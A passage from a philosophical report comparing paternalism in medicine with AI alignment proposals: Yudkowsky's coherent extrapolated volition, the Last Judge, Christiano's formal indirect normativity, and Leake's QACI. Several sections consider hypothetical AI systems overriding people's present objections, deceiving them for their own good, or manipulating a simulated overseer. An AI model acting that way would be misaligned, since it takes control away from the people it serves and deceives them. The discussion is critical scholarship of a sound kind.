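These selves may disagree. Mr. R.'s deepest values might be incoherent, and making them coherent might change them. A doctor who appeals to his "real" values should therefore say which self she means. Otherwise, she could cite whichever self supports the treatment she already prefers.

Ben-Moshe calls interference internal or external paternalism, and he uses each term in two senses. The constitutive sense concerns what makes the patient's judgement a mistake. If it conflicts with what his own true or ideal self would think, the paternalism is internal. If a doctor gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society considers his religion mistaken, it is external. The epistemic sense concerns whether the patient could come to accept the standard by deliberating. The two senses can come apart, as these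 examples show:

| Where the standard comes from | The patient could accept it by deliberating | The patient could not |
|---|---|---|
| His own true or ideal self | Mr. R. could reason his way back to wanting to live for his family | His old values favour living, but only a nonrational conversion would restore them |
| Somewhere else, such as society | The Witness could be reasoned out of his objection to blood | No reasoning from his own beliefs would lead him to give it up |

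Ben-Moshe thinks interference is easiest to justify when it is internal in both senses, because Mr. R.'s doctors would then be relying on a judgement he could reach himself. If he could return to his old values only through a nonrational conversion, they would feel as foreign to him as a stranger's, even though they were once his.

Ben-Moshe also says that the true or ideal self has authority partly because it would endorse deferring to itself. This adds little, because both sides in a dispute can endorse deferring to themselves. The young Russian thought that his wife should defer to him, and he thought so again in middle age, after his other views had changed. The endorsement that matters is the one the patient could give from his current perspective, as the recognition condition requires.

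### What recognition can justify

The condition gives Mr. R.'s doctors a reason to wait and talk to him, but it also limits what they may do in the meantime. If they sincerely believe he could deliberate his way back to his old values, they shouldn't do anything that would damage his ability to deliberate. Leaving the ventilator connected for now is compatible with this, but sedating him or lying about his prognosis would not be. Ben-Moshe adds that doctors should know the patient well, or rely on someone who does, and should keep explaining to people who can hold them accountable why they think the patient could return to his old values. An intern who met Mr. R. last week should therefore listen to his wife before making claims about who he really is.

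This makes the condition more demanding than it first appears. Margo could hardly meet it, because she can't work through an argument about the value of her intellect, so it can't justify following her directive over her present wishes. The Russian meets it only if he could be reasoned back into socialism. He remembers and understands his old ideals, but he can understand why he once asked for the promise without accepting that it should still bind him.

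Ben-Moshe goes further and suggests that internal paternalism might be a form of soft paternalism, which protects people, like Mill's man on the collapsing bridge, from choices that are not fully voluntary or informed. He accepts that Mr. R. isn't misinformed or incompetent, but argues that Mr. R.'s choice may still not be fully his own if it conflicts with his deepest values. But a person's values can change after a catastrophe. If a competent patient's choice counts as less than fully his own whenever it departs from what he used to say, the patients who most need to reconsider their lives will find it hardest to have their decisions accepted.

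Ben-Moshe admits that Mr. R. may never have had settled values about paralysis, that those values may have changed, and that his doctors may be projecting their own values onto him. Ben-Moshe doesn't claim to have shown that hospitals should permit internal paternalism, since the risks may outweigh the benefits.

Two further problems would remain even if the doctors knew Mr. R. well. First, he might be able to accept more than one standard by deliberating. He might decide to live after thinking about his children's weddings, or decide to die after thinking about decades on a ventilator, without making a mistake in either case. Then even if he could return to his old values, that wouldn't show that they have more authority than his new ones. Second, the doctors may be unable to tell deliberation from adaptation. If, after a year on the ventilator, Mr. R. wanted to live, he might have remembered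 what he cared about, or he might have become used to his new life. Either could be good for him, but only the first would show that his doctors had followed a standard he could reach by reasoning.

Above all, a person who could accept a standard later has not thereby given anyone permission to enforce it now. Mr. R.'s wife needs no authority over him to remind him of what he said two years ago and ask whether he still believes any of it, but the doctors do need authority to keep him on the ventilator, even for a week. Ben-Moshe sets no fixed time after which they should give way, because it depends on the patient and his situation. Until they do, Mr. R. has to go on living in a condition he has asked them to end, because they predict that he will come to agree with them.

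## Coherent extrapolated volition and the objections of the present self

Mr. R.'s doctors keep him on a ventilator because they predict that he will come to agree with them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed acting on such predictions for everyone alive. He thought the first job of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, should be to work out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition and act on it. He presented this as his current plan, declared part of it obsolete within two days, and said he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. He thought choosing a goal was easier than designing an AI that could pursue one without wiping out humanity, and most of the essay assumes that somebody has solved the harder problem.

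### From a box to an AI

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B. Yudkowsky gives four reasons why handing over box A wouldn't help Fred. He would be disappointed when he opened it. He would regret choosing box A, but would never have regretted choosing box B. He asked for box A only because he thought it held the diamond. And he would have asked for box B if he had known the diamond was there.

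Only the third of these reasons is about what Fred wants now. The others are about a later Fred, who has opened a box or learned something. A later self's satisfaction can be misleading. If Owen Wingrave's family had talked him into enlisting, he might have been satisfied too.

Yudkowsky lists several things a helper who knows where the diamond is could do. The helper could tell Fred, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, destroy box A with a flamethrower, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him make his mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. Some of these options leave the choice with Fred, while others take it away or deceive him, so the helper can't work out how to treat him just from knowing that his volition is for box B.

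Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence. He asks what Fred's volition implies about the code of a safe AI. To answer, Fred would need whole fields of knowledge, new skills, answers to moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask, and perhaps greater intelligence. Even a successful crash course would take years, and Fred might end up writing different AIs depending on how those years went. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of these educated Freds, who have rejected so much of what his people believe.

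He leaves that question open, but points out that some of Fred's present wishes already apply. Fred doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he wouldn't want anyone to build an AI that covered the solar system with paperclips. Fred's present wishes are much easier to connect to a ban on this disaster than to a complete design.

In the diamond case, the Fred who knows where the diamond is resembles the real one so closely that we just say "Fred wants box B" and don't notice that we have imagined someone else. In the AI case, nearly everything in the answer comes from the imagined Fred. Yudkowsky warns that calling something a process for extrapolating volition doesn't make it one. Somebody could replace Fred with a potted plant and read the answer from its waving leaves, and Yudkowsky thinks Fred would object to that.

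### What the definition changes about a person

Yudkowsky defines coherent extrapolated volition, in terms he calls poetic, as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. "Knew more" covers the diamond example. For "thought faster", he imagines someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week's thought would see and prefer a method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. The phrase also covers thinking more cleverly, for instance with more neurons, which can take the extrapolated self well beyond what the original understands.

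The third clause changes character as well as knowledge. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred simply hates Steve, and the rest is rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. His wish to stop hating would grow stronger even after he learned that no such beings exist. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

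Like Enoch's patient who wishes he weren't afraid of needles, Fred already wants to be rid of the desire in question. That is a better basis for speaking on his behalf than a stranger's opinion of his character. But the example is persuasive partly because Steve has a right not to be murdered, whatever Fred's volition turns out to be. The clause is harder to apply to the drinker at the bar, who is ashamed of his drinking on some mornings and cheerful about it on others, so whoever extrapolates his volition has to decide how much the shame counts.

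Yudkowsky includes the clause "had grown up farther together" because people don't form their values alone. He doesn't want to model the person you would become in a padded cell, so the AI would also have to predict how people would influence one another. He hopes this will capture the social forces that make people nicer, and suggests that the process might leave out others, such as the most appealing trash television. The clause makes the extrapolation more realistic, but it also means that the extrapolated self who represents Fred may have changed its mind under the influence of people Fred will never meet.

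Finally, volition should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". The process should count only the desires and traits that a person would want it to count, so it must establish whether Fred wants a desire included before establishing what kind of AI he wants. This is the closest the definition comes to requiring Fred's authorisation. It gives the present Fred some control over who speaks for him, provided he is the one who decides this. If an improved Fred decides instead, the extrapolated self is approving its own construction, which adds as little as an ideal self's endorsement of deferring to itself. Yudkowsky's wording allows both readings, since he writes both of what Fred "wants" and of what you "would want".

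A later answer in the essay helps a little. The process needs some account of wisdom before it can begin with a wiser Fred, and it has to get that account from the present Fred. Otherwise it would be like asking which definition of "flongy", a made-up word, you would choose if you were flongier, which you can't answer without already knowing what the word means. Yudkowsky suggests asking how Fred would define wisdom if he knew more, then asking the Fred who is wiser by that definition, and so on. The present Fred therefore sets the initial direction, but improved Freds can change it in later rounds.

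### How far the answer is from the original

Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation can be shaky, and calls them ad hoc. Spread is unpredictability, as when you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow for reasons that are random, unknown or too hard to compute. Muddle is self-contradiction. If you wouldn't want a banana once you had one, but would complain indignantly if you didn't get one, your volition about bananas is muddled. Distance is how hard it would be to explain your volition to your present self, and how firm the steps were that led to it. The examples in this table are also his:

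| Distance | How the present self would respond | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ground zero | This is the person's actual decision | Fred asks for box A |
| Short | Would readily agree after an explanation | Fred wants box B |
| Medium | Would need long education and argument, after which it would seem obvious | Fred gives up his plan to kill Steve |
| Long | Would find it incomprehensible | Fred's remote future self places enormous value on cheesecake |

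Distance is similar to what this report calls recognition, but the scale doesn't cover an answer that Fred fully understands and still rejects. At medium distance, education is supposed to lead Fred to agree, and at long distance he can't follow the answer at all. If Mr. R. spent months discussing the case for staying alive, understood every step and still wanted to die, the scale couldn't measure how far he is from the self who wants to live.

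Distance also depends on what people are used to. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, we would treat Fred's regret about Steve as a short-distance matter, like his regret about the boxes. An extrapolated self could then seem closer to the original because customs had changed, although Fred's attitude to Steve was the same.

For long distances, Yudkowsky would let medium-distance selves decide whether to trust the selves beyond them. He can imagine handing the world over to a volition he couldn't comprehend, but he would want "a comprehensible reason" for doing so. This is sensible. Patients trust surgeons whose methods they don't understand, but they can ask about a surgeon's record before agreeing to an operation. Fred would need years of education before he could assess the medium-distance self giving him the reason.

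### When Fred has heard the argument

Between human beings, Yudkowsky sides with the present self. He thinks a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend, Fred, says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky also thinks nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred is protesting, so he rejects the rulers Berlin criticised. He allows exceptions, such as between parents and children, but calls them dangerous.

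He gives two reasons for this rule: people are bad at extrapolating one another, and they have an evolved tendency to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". Both are faults in the person doing the extrapolating, so neither reason would apply to a machine without those faults. He does not argue here that the decision belongs to Fred.

Yudkowsky therefore says that different precautions apply to genies. Someone might give Fred a genie that tries to explain why his wish is dangerous, but grants it anyway after Fred orders it to stop answering back. If the wish kills Fred, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving him the genie and shooting him.

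This is a good reason not to build such a genie, but it doesn't justify building one that does what an extrapolated Fred would want instead. A barman who knows there is petrol in the bottle can refuse to pour it without any authority over the customer, but he would need authority to lock the customer in and serve him what a wiser version of the customer would have ordered. A powerful AI could likewise refuse a dangerous wish without imposing a different one.

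When asked what happens if someone disagrees with the result of the extrapolation, Yudkowsky replies that it "has no moral authority" and that only a fool would treat it as a god. He says he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it, because he needs to make his own decisions in order to grow up. But in the same answer he calls arguing with your own extrapolated volition silly and harmful, since you would be opposing where you would otherwise have ended up.

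Fred would thus be free to disagree, but the AI would still act. It wouldn't argue with him, because Yudkowsky thinks that people should invent their own philosophies and wants an AI that will "shut up and help". Denying that the AI has moral authority avoids Berlin's "monstrous impersonation", but it doesn't explain what gives anyone the right to start such an AI.

Yudkowsky's answer seems to be that humanity is in an emergency. He guesses that people would want only first aid from the AI, not decisions about their whole future, and he expects their own votes to take over once they are wise enough. This resembles holding a man back from a collapsing bridge until an interpreter arrives. But Yudkowsky expects the handover when people's decisions have come to match their volitions, so Fred's own decisions would prevail only after he had largely stopped disagreeing with his extrapolated self.

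### Why warnings need less agreement than commands

In the essay, Yudkowsky at first limits what distant selves can do. He proposes that the AI should need less agreement to prevent a specific outcome than to bring one about. Distance, muddle and spread would therefore weaken a command much faster than a warning. His example is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will care enormously about cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a good reason to stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes.

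The asymmetry makes sense because preserving a cheesecake usually leaves people more options than forcing them to eat one. But Fred can't just ignore these warnings. Yudkowsky defines the AI's influence as the acts it carries out and the pressure it applies, so a distant self that calls "Stop!" may stop him. The government's ban on gin is also only a "don't". It removes just one drink from the drinker's future, but that may be the only drink he cares about.

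The process should also leave options open where it can't predict what people would want. Some possible futures depend on decisions nobody has made yet, and Yudkowsky wants the AI to wait for those decisions. If the extrapolation as a whole became too chaotic, the AI would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

This rule would suit Greenie, whose ideal selves recommend different careers. An AI that couldn't tell whether she would become a scientist or a conservationist would leave the choice to her because it couldn't predict her, not because the choice was hers. If it could predict with near certainty that she would become a scientist, the rule would give it no reason to wait, so the rule gives the least protection to the people who are easiest to predict.

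Yudkowsky soon realised that he had been conflating the starting process, which is meant to find out what arrangement people want, with a "Nice Place to Live", an arrangement they might then choose to live under. He moved the rules about influence from the first to the second. If the starting process required too much agreement, people might never be able to escape the programmers' first attempt. A rule that everyone must compromise, for example, would be very hard to remove, because people would have to compromise about removing it. The rules could still appear in the starting process, but only if they didn't get in the way of such changes.

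The concern is reasonable, but acting on it removes the clearest protection for the original at the stage when the AI can rewrite everything. Some protection remains, though none of it lets the present Fred refuse. The extrapolation still begins with the present self, and Yudkowsky says that a person's immediate decision counts for something in their volition, although a future self's predictable horror may outweigh it. He still wants the AI to fail when it finds no coherent answer, rather than force one. He also says he wouldn't object to a starting rule under which long-distance selves could veto what medium-distance selves agreed on.

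Yudkowsky guesses that people's volitions would produce a successor with a built-in Bill of Rights. He won't write one into the starting process because he would expect to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. Anyone who wants to protect the original at the start has to decide whether the extrapolated selves can remove a right. If they can't, its author's mistakes become permanent, but if they can, it protects the original only as long as they choose to keep it.

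### Whether the past should have a veto

Perhaps the programmers should look at the predicted outcome before setting the AI irrevocably in motion, but Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that federal law had overruled white voters in the states and recognized Black people as people. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether ending slavery had been a good idea if it led there. He thinks something in humanity's future is guaranteed to horrify us too, however well things go.

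The example is a good reason to distrust horror as evidence, but it bears less on whether people may refuse changes to their own lives. A visitor from 1800 who vetoed the year 2000 would be deciding for millions of other people, including the descendants of slaves, who never gave him authority over them. His veto would be illegitimate even if he spoke perfectly for himself. He would have a much better claim if he only refused to live in 2000 himself. Unlike the visitor, many of the people whom the AI would extrapolate would have to live in the future it makes.

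We can judge the visitor's horror because we are familiar with what horrifies him, but the programmers would be in his position. Yudkowsky says we might be shocked by a world without private property, or by one in which everyone is "uploaded whether they like it or not", with their minds running on computers. A forecast of the second could show moral progress that the viewer can't yet appreciate, or a disaster, and the viewer would feel much the same about either.

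One possible safeguard is the Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who looks at the predicted outcome and either approves or vetoes it. The judge can stop the AI but can't adjust the result to suit their own taste. Yudkowsky isn't sure that the finished theory will require a judge, and says it is hard to set one up safely. But when a questioner worries that the process might coerce people, his main reassurance is that the Last Judge "has to say 'Yes' first".

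Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, uses the ancient Greeks to illustrate the same difficulty. If the Greeks had programmed an AI with their own values, it might have pursued glorious deaths in battle. Suppose they instead build one to extrapolate their volition, look at the result, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in it. They will be tempted to override it. But if they refuse to look and have made a programming mistake, the AI may turn their world into paperclips. One suggested compromise is to have a judge inspect the result in a room with explosives that go off if the judge rejects it, so that the programmers learn only that they must stop.

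The Last Judge is an actual person, so nobody has to interpret her refusal for it to count. This makes her a better safeguard than any rule about hypothetical selves. But the programmers choose her, most of humanity has never heard of her, and she can't use her single yes-or-no verdict to report that Fred wants to be left out. She also acts only once, before the start, so she can prevent a catastrophe that she recognises but can't stand in for the later objections of billions of people.

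### An exit that only extrapolated selves can open

Yudkowsky thinks his proposal includes a way out. If our extrapolated volitions didn't want the AI to act on them, the AI would replace itself with something else or shut down in an orderly way. He writes that if we scream, the rules change, and that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". He contrasts this with plans to give an AI a few great moral principles, which would leave no way out if the principles were wrong.

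To see who can use this exit, suppose the AI serves only Fred and has no other safeguards. There are four possibilities:

| What Fred says now | What the extrapolated Fred would say | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | Stops |
| Stop | Continue | Continues |
| Continue | Stop | Stops |
| Continue | Continue | Continues |

The last column always matches the middle one. Fred's present objection can still matter indirectly, because it is part of what the AI extrapolates from and might change the result. But if his extrapolated self would say "continue", nothing Fred says is enough to stop the AI.

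Yudkowsky says that if the AI predicted that people wouldn't want "a mere machine without an immortal soul" to predict them, the attempt to extrapolate their volition would fail harmlessly. But suppose that Fred makes this objection and would stop believing in souls if he knew more. His extrapolated self would not object, so the AI would carry on, even though Fred had asked it to stop for a reason that mattered to him.

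Two points favor the exit. First, it protects Fred in the third row of the table, where he would come to regret something he can't foresee and an ordinary off switch wouldn't help him. Second, his extrapolated self might respect his wish to be left alone even if it didn't share his reasons. Yudkowsky says that the process takes people's wish for freedom into account, and many wise people accept refusals they consider foolish. But Fred would then depend on his extrapolated self's goodwill, and Shemmer's criticism of ideal advisers suggests that more knowledge doesn't guarantee goodwill.

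The exit is least reliable when the extrapolation has gone wrong, because the AI uses that extrapolation to decide whether to stop. If it had modelled Fred as a potted plant, it would base the decision on that model. An objection from the real Fred could reveal the error, but only if it counted separately from the model. This is also the best argument for the Last Judge, whose decision doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

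A comment on the forum post *CEV* proposes a different rule, under which the AI may do for a group only what the group's current mind and extrapolated ideal mind agree on. The commenter wants to reassure people that their actual selves have some control, "rather than just the AI's simulations of us". Under this rule the AI would continue only in the last row of the table. It could refuse Fred's dangerous wish, because his extrapolated self would reject it, but it couldn't impose a plan that Fred himself rejected.

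The drawback is that the AI couldn't give first aid to people who didn't understand the emergency and refused its help. The rule also still relies partly on extrapolated selves. When groups conflict, the commenter would have the AI follow moral rules that the groups' combined ideal mind would choose, so an actual refusal would no longer be final. Still, where only Fred's own life is at stake, he can use the rule without first becoming someone else, which he can't do with the built-in exit.

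### Speaking for one person and combining many

These problems would arise even if Fred were the only person alive, and combining billions of volitions creates others. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%. He prefers a collective process to one that follows each person's volition separately, because a collective process could later decide to let individuals go their own way, but separate processes couldn't later become collective. He admits that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. Fred could therefore be overruled by other people's extrapolated selves as well as his own.

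More extrapolation may not make people agree. *CEV* points out that a Marxist and a libertarian may treat their neighbours much the same way, but would probably disagree completely about how to redesign the universe. Arbital's answer is that the AI should act only where people's volitions agree. It would protect everyone from being turned into paperclips but wouldn't choose their pizza toppings. Fred could still choose his own dinner, but he would have no control over anything on which most other people's extrapolated selves agreed.

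### Later versions and alternatives

Arbital still describes coherent extrapolated volition as the ideal goal for a superintelligence, but no longer as a goal for the first one. The first should instead carry out some limited task that gets humanity out of immediate danger. People might then make extrapolated volition the goal of a second AI, if they were extremely confident they could make it pursue such a complicated goal. The delay gives people more time to find mistakes, and perhaps to ask one another whether they want the second AI at all.

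The page adds a check in case most of humanity turns out to be selfish even after extrapolation. The AI would first work out everyone's combined volition, and then the combined volition of the people who had contributed to the project, which could only approve or reject the first. If the contributors' volition rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's extrapolated minds that would ignore others if they had unchecked power. If the contributors' volition rejected that result too, the AI would shut down. This might protect people from a cruel majority, but the contributors who decide are themselves extrapolated, so once again no actual person has to approve the result.

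A more promising idea on Arbital is that people could agree on the procedure beforehand. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron can still agree to let experiments settle it. Similarly, people with different values could agree now on what the builders of a future AI should do with it. Unlike hypothetical consent, such an agreement would be a real act of authorisation. But people would be agreeing to accept an unknown result, and the page acknowledges that agreement is easier when the AI hasn't produced an answer or doesn't reveal it. The agreement also couldn't include everyone. Arbital's proposal would extrapolate young children and uncontacted tribes, because ignoring them would be unfair, but they can't vote for or against anything. Fred of the Islets would be among those represented without being asked.

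Kazeev and Phan (2026) look beyond people's immediate preferences but don't let extrapolated volition decide everything. In *Position*, a paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, they object that coherent extrapolated volition is "volitional all the way down", because what counts as correct still depends on what humanity would want. They propose that AI should aim at competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. If an AI concluded that idealised humanity would approve of some well-meant deceptions, it would deceive people under Yudkowsky's proposal but not under theirs.

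A helper who secretly moves Fred's diamond into box A gives him what he wants, and his extrapolated self might not mind the trick. Kazeev and Phan would forbid the helper to claim that the diamond had been there all along, whatever that self thought. Their limits would protect the present Fred from one kind of manipulation, but he hasn't authorised them either. Kazeev and Phan defend the limits partly as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want, which is also an appeal to a more reflective self. However, they want developers to publish the limits and let affected communities challenge them, a process in which actual people can take part.

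*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) pays more attention to who chooses. It argues that AI systems should support human flourishing and treats Yudkowsky's proposal as a forerunner, but it doesn't assume that flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent endpoint. It distinguishes guidance that users consent to, in which they authorise a system to help them act on their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those goals for them. The drinker could ask an AI system to discourage him from ordering gin. A company that inferred from his browsing history that he would rather be sober, and quietly steered him away from bars, would be acting without his permission.

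Consent of this kind can still go out of date. If the drinker tells the system on Friday to ignore what he told it on Monday, somebody has to decide which request counts. The Russian's wife faced much the same problem after twenty years. Laukkonen and colleagues say that users must remain able to decide what a system pursues. That favours the drinker's Friday request, unless on Monday he asked for protection against exactly this kind of reversal.

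AI developers already appeal to reflective endorsement on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave. Anthropic considers it acceptable for people to rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their own skills. The imagined endorsement fills a gap in what the person has said, and it usually stays close to their present views.

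Anthropic also tells Claude not to assume too much about what users "really" want, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It says users have a right to make decisions about matters within their own life and purview. If a user wants to fix a bug in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can explain its concerns but should then try to fix the bug the user's way. This is close to the rule Yudkowsky recommended between people. If a user insisted on the programming equivalent of box A, Claude would say that the diamond was probably in box B, and would then give the user box A.

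## A simulated person given unlimited time to think

Yudkowsky called his definition of volition poetic, and nobody could program a computer with a phrase like "more the people we wished we were". Eight years later, in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Paul Christiano (2012) tried to define an extrapolated self mathematically. The term "indirect normativity", which he borrowed from Nick Bostrom, covers attempts to specify an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions (an example from the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*). Christiano doesn't think his definition adequately solves the problem of controlling AI, but he claims that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise goal that is "not terrible", meaning that it wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

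### From a recording to a goal

Suppose the person is Marta, a schoolteacher with two young sons. The definition then has four steps:

1. Researchers record what Marta perceives and how she responds.
2. They define a model of her as the simplest one that fits the whole record.
3. They describe, again in mathematics, an environment in which this model has an enormously powerful computer and as much time as it wants.
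4. Whatever the model finally decides on becomes the AI's goal.

In simplified notation, let *x*ᵢ be everything Marta had perceived up to moment *i*, and *y*ᵢ what she did next. The model *M* is the shortest program for which *M*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ at every recorded moment. If *E* is the environment, the goal is *U* = *E*(*M*), the result of running *M* in *E* until it finishes.

Nobody needs to be able to calculate *U*. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares it to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but infeasible to calculate. The AI could estimate *U* by reasoning about what someone like Marta would conclude, or by watching her and asking her questions. The output can be a single number. The simulated Marta could use her computer to simulate a world that contains the AI and score how well things go there, and the AI would try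 to make the score high.

In a later comment on *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano separates two ideas in the proposal. The first is to fit a model to a record of behaviour, which he thinks other methods have mostly superseded. The second, which he considers more important, is to extrapolate people's values by seeing what they would do in a favourable environment.

### What the mathematics settles

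Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* also gives a verbal version, in which a world is as good as he would judge it to be after idealised reflection. This leaves open what the reflection involves and when it ends. The formal version specifies a particular person, recorded on particular days, who thinks in a particular environment until she gives an answer, and it leaves some decisions to her. The simulated drinker would decide for himself how much his occasional shame should count, whereas under Yudkowsky's proposal that decision fell to whoever extrapolated his volition. Christiano told readers that they wouldn't want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise definition at least lets people make precise objections.

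One objection is that the people who build the model still make ethical choices. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger, which can make people less charitable and less clear-headed. That is a reason to leave it out of the model, but having been hungry also helps people sympathise with others who suffer. Somebody also has to decide how long the simulation runs, and hardly anyone has useful intuitions about that.

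The definition assumes that Marta stays sane. Christiano isn't worried that minds are fragile, because a slightly faulty model soon makes bad predictions, so observers can rule it out. That works for behaviour like that in the record, but no recording shows what solitude would do to Marta in her second century. If the real Marta would have a breakdown under those conditions, a perfect model would too.

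She also has to avoid being corrupted. With such a powerful computer, she could build AIs inside the simulation, and one of them might deceive her. The AI outside the simulation benefits if she settles on a goal that is easy to achieve, so readers in 2012 asked whether it might find a way to influence her. One reply was that the simulation should take no input from that AI. This protects her at first, but she may eventually need to model the AI to direct it.

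Unlimited time doesn't help someone who doesn't want to reconsider. In the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a questioner worries that competition for social status may make people want to freeze their moral views. The questioner was asking about a different design, but Marta could bring the same wish into Christiano's simulation. *E*(*M*) also doesn't require the simulated Marta to answer on the original's behalf. Researchers could leave her instructions to do so, but she could ignore them.

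### A relay of single days

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) requires a user to think for a day, rather than for centuries. The AI sends her a large file of random text, called the question, and she sends back a text file, called the answer. The rest of the AI starts running only after she answers, with a goal that depends on what she would have answered if the question file had contained something else.

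The first imagined file might contain a request for a utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes, that represents human values. The next contains her answer and a request to improve it. This continues until she begins an answer with an agreed phrase that marks it as final, followed by formal mathematics that the AI can use without interpreting ordinary language. Leake and Persson later wrote out the scheme itself as mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*.

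A chain of 36,500 such days contains a century of thought, but nobody in it is more than a day older than the user was at the start. Each imagined user starts with the same friends and habits, so isolation has little time to change her. The real day also ends before the AI begins to pursue its goal, which makes it hard for the AI to manipulate her. But each user learns about the earlier days only from a file, and a persuasive mistake can pass from one file to the next. Leake suggests longer intervals, more people and perhaps video calls between them, but longer intervals would bring back some of the problems with Christiano's centuries-long version.

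An imagined user could also infer that she is imagined if she opens her file and finds a sensible question, because the real file is random.

### Whether the thinker is a person

If she can infer that, she may herself be a person. Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) warns that an AI told to model the world may form models of people "that are people themselves", though not necessarily the people being modelled. The AI might then create and destroy people merely by making predictions.

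A nonperson predicate is a test that would prevent this. In LessWrong's definition, it returns 1 for every person and either 0 or 1 for anything else, so a program that gets a 0 is definitely not a person. Returning 1 for a pocket calculator does little harm, but returning 0 for a person could be a disaster. To be useful, the test must also return 0 for some programs complex enough to model people well, and running the test must not create a person.

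The simulated Marta is a poor candidate for a 0, which would require the test to establish that she isn't conscious. Her designers chose the program because it responds as Marta would, including by telling them that she is lonely, though this doesn't prove that she is conscious.

The AI could estimate her answer without running the whole simulation. But a rough estimate may miss what she would conclude after centuries of thinking, and a detailed one may itself be a person. Leake hopes that an AI with the right goal would care about people inside its own computations as much as people outside them. But the AI needs the simulated users' answers to learn its goal, so it might create those people before it has learned to care about them.

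### What three centuries would do to Marta

If the simulated Marta is a person, she can acquire interests of her own. Suppose she works for three hundred years, creates other people for company, marries one of them, and ends up living in a village of two thousand friends. The real Marta wants the AI to end poverty and keep her sons safe. The simulated Marta wants that too, but she last saw the boys three centuries ago, and she believes the village will stop when she submits her answer. So she defines a goal that requires the AI to spend a tenth of its computing power running the village forever.

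The simulated Marta may be sane and have all her facts right. If the villagers are people, they have a claim to go on living, and the real Marta might accept it. But the simulation is supposed to establish what Marta wants, not what the villagers are owed. The simulated Marta is meant to act for the real one, and she now has her own stake in the outcome. A judge might well award the villagers something, but wouldn't let someone who was married to one of them decide how much.

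The designers could promise to keep the village running whatever she answered, so she would have no reason to delay or bargain. It would be harder to make her care about the boys as she did when she last saw them.

If the AI only estimates her answer, there may be no village and nobody to save. But an accurate estimate would still include her request for a tenth of the AI's computing power, so the AI would have to set that aside because of friendships that never existed. QACI would reduce this problem because a day is too short to found a village, but an imagined user might still want to keep living after the day ends.

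### The view Carlsmith calls idealizing subjectivism

The simulated Marta's conflict of interest can explain what went wrong with her. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith asks what would make an idealisation right or wrong when there is no such conflict. He examines a view he calls idealizing subjectivism, according to which something is valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, the person would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealisation. The words "and because" mean that the idealised attitudes make the thing valuable, rather than revealing a value it already had.

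Carlsmith has treated this view as something like his best guess about the nature of value. It lets people be wrong about what they value without requiring values that exist independently of anyone's attitudes. He gives eight examples of such mistakes. In one, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot built by mischievous aliens. In another, Betty is passionate about a cause only because she wants to impress a friend, and would reject her passion if she knew why she had it. In a third, Harriet has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail, and wishes she didn't.

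Carlsmith thinks only Alfred, of the eight, is basically making a simple mistake about how to get what he wants. In most of the other cases, idealising the person means deciding which of their conflicting parts should win. He contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot with "maximize paperclips!" written in a special slot in its program. Engineers could make Clippy cleverer and check that the slot's contents hadn't changed. People have no such slot, so we can't idealise someone while holding her values fixed, and on this view her values are whatever the procedure produces.

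### The galaxy and the puppies

Carlsmith then imagines a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him its ideal world, in which light bounces between tiny mirrored machines that compute something humans have no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, and offers an analogy with abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is probably no.

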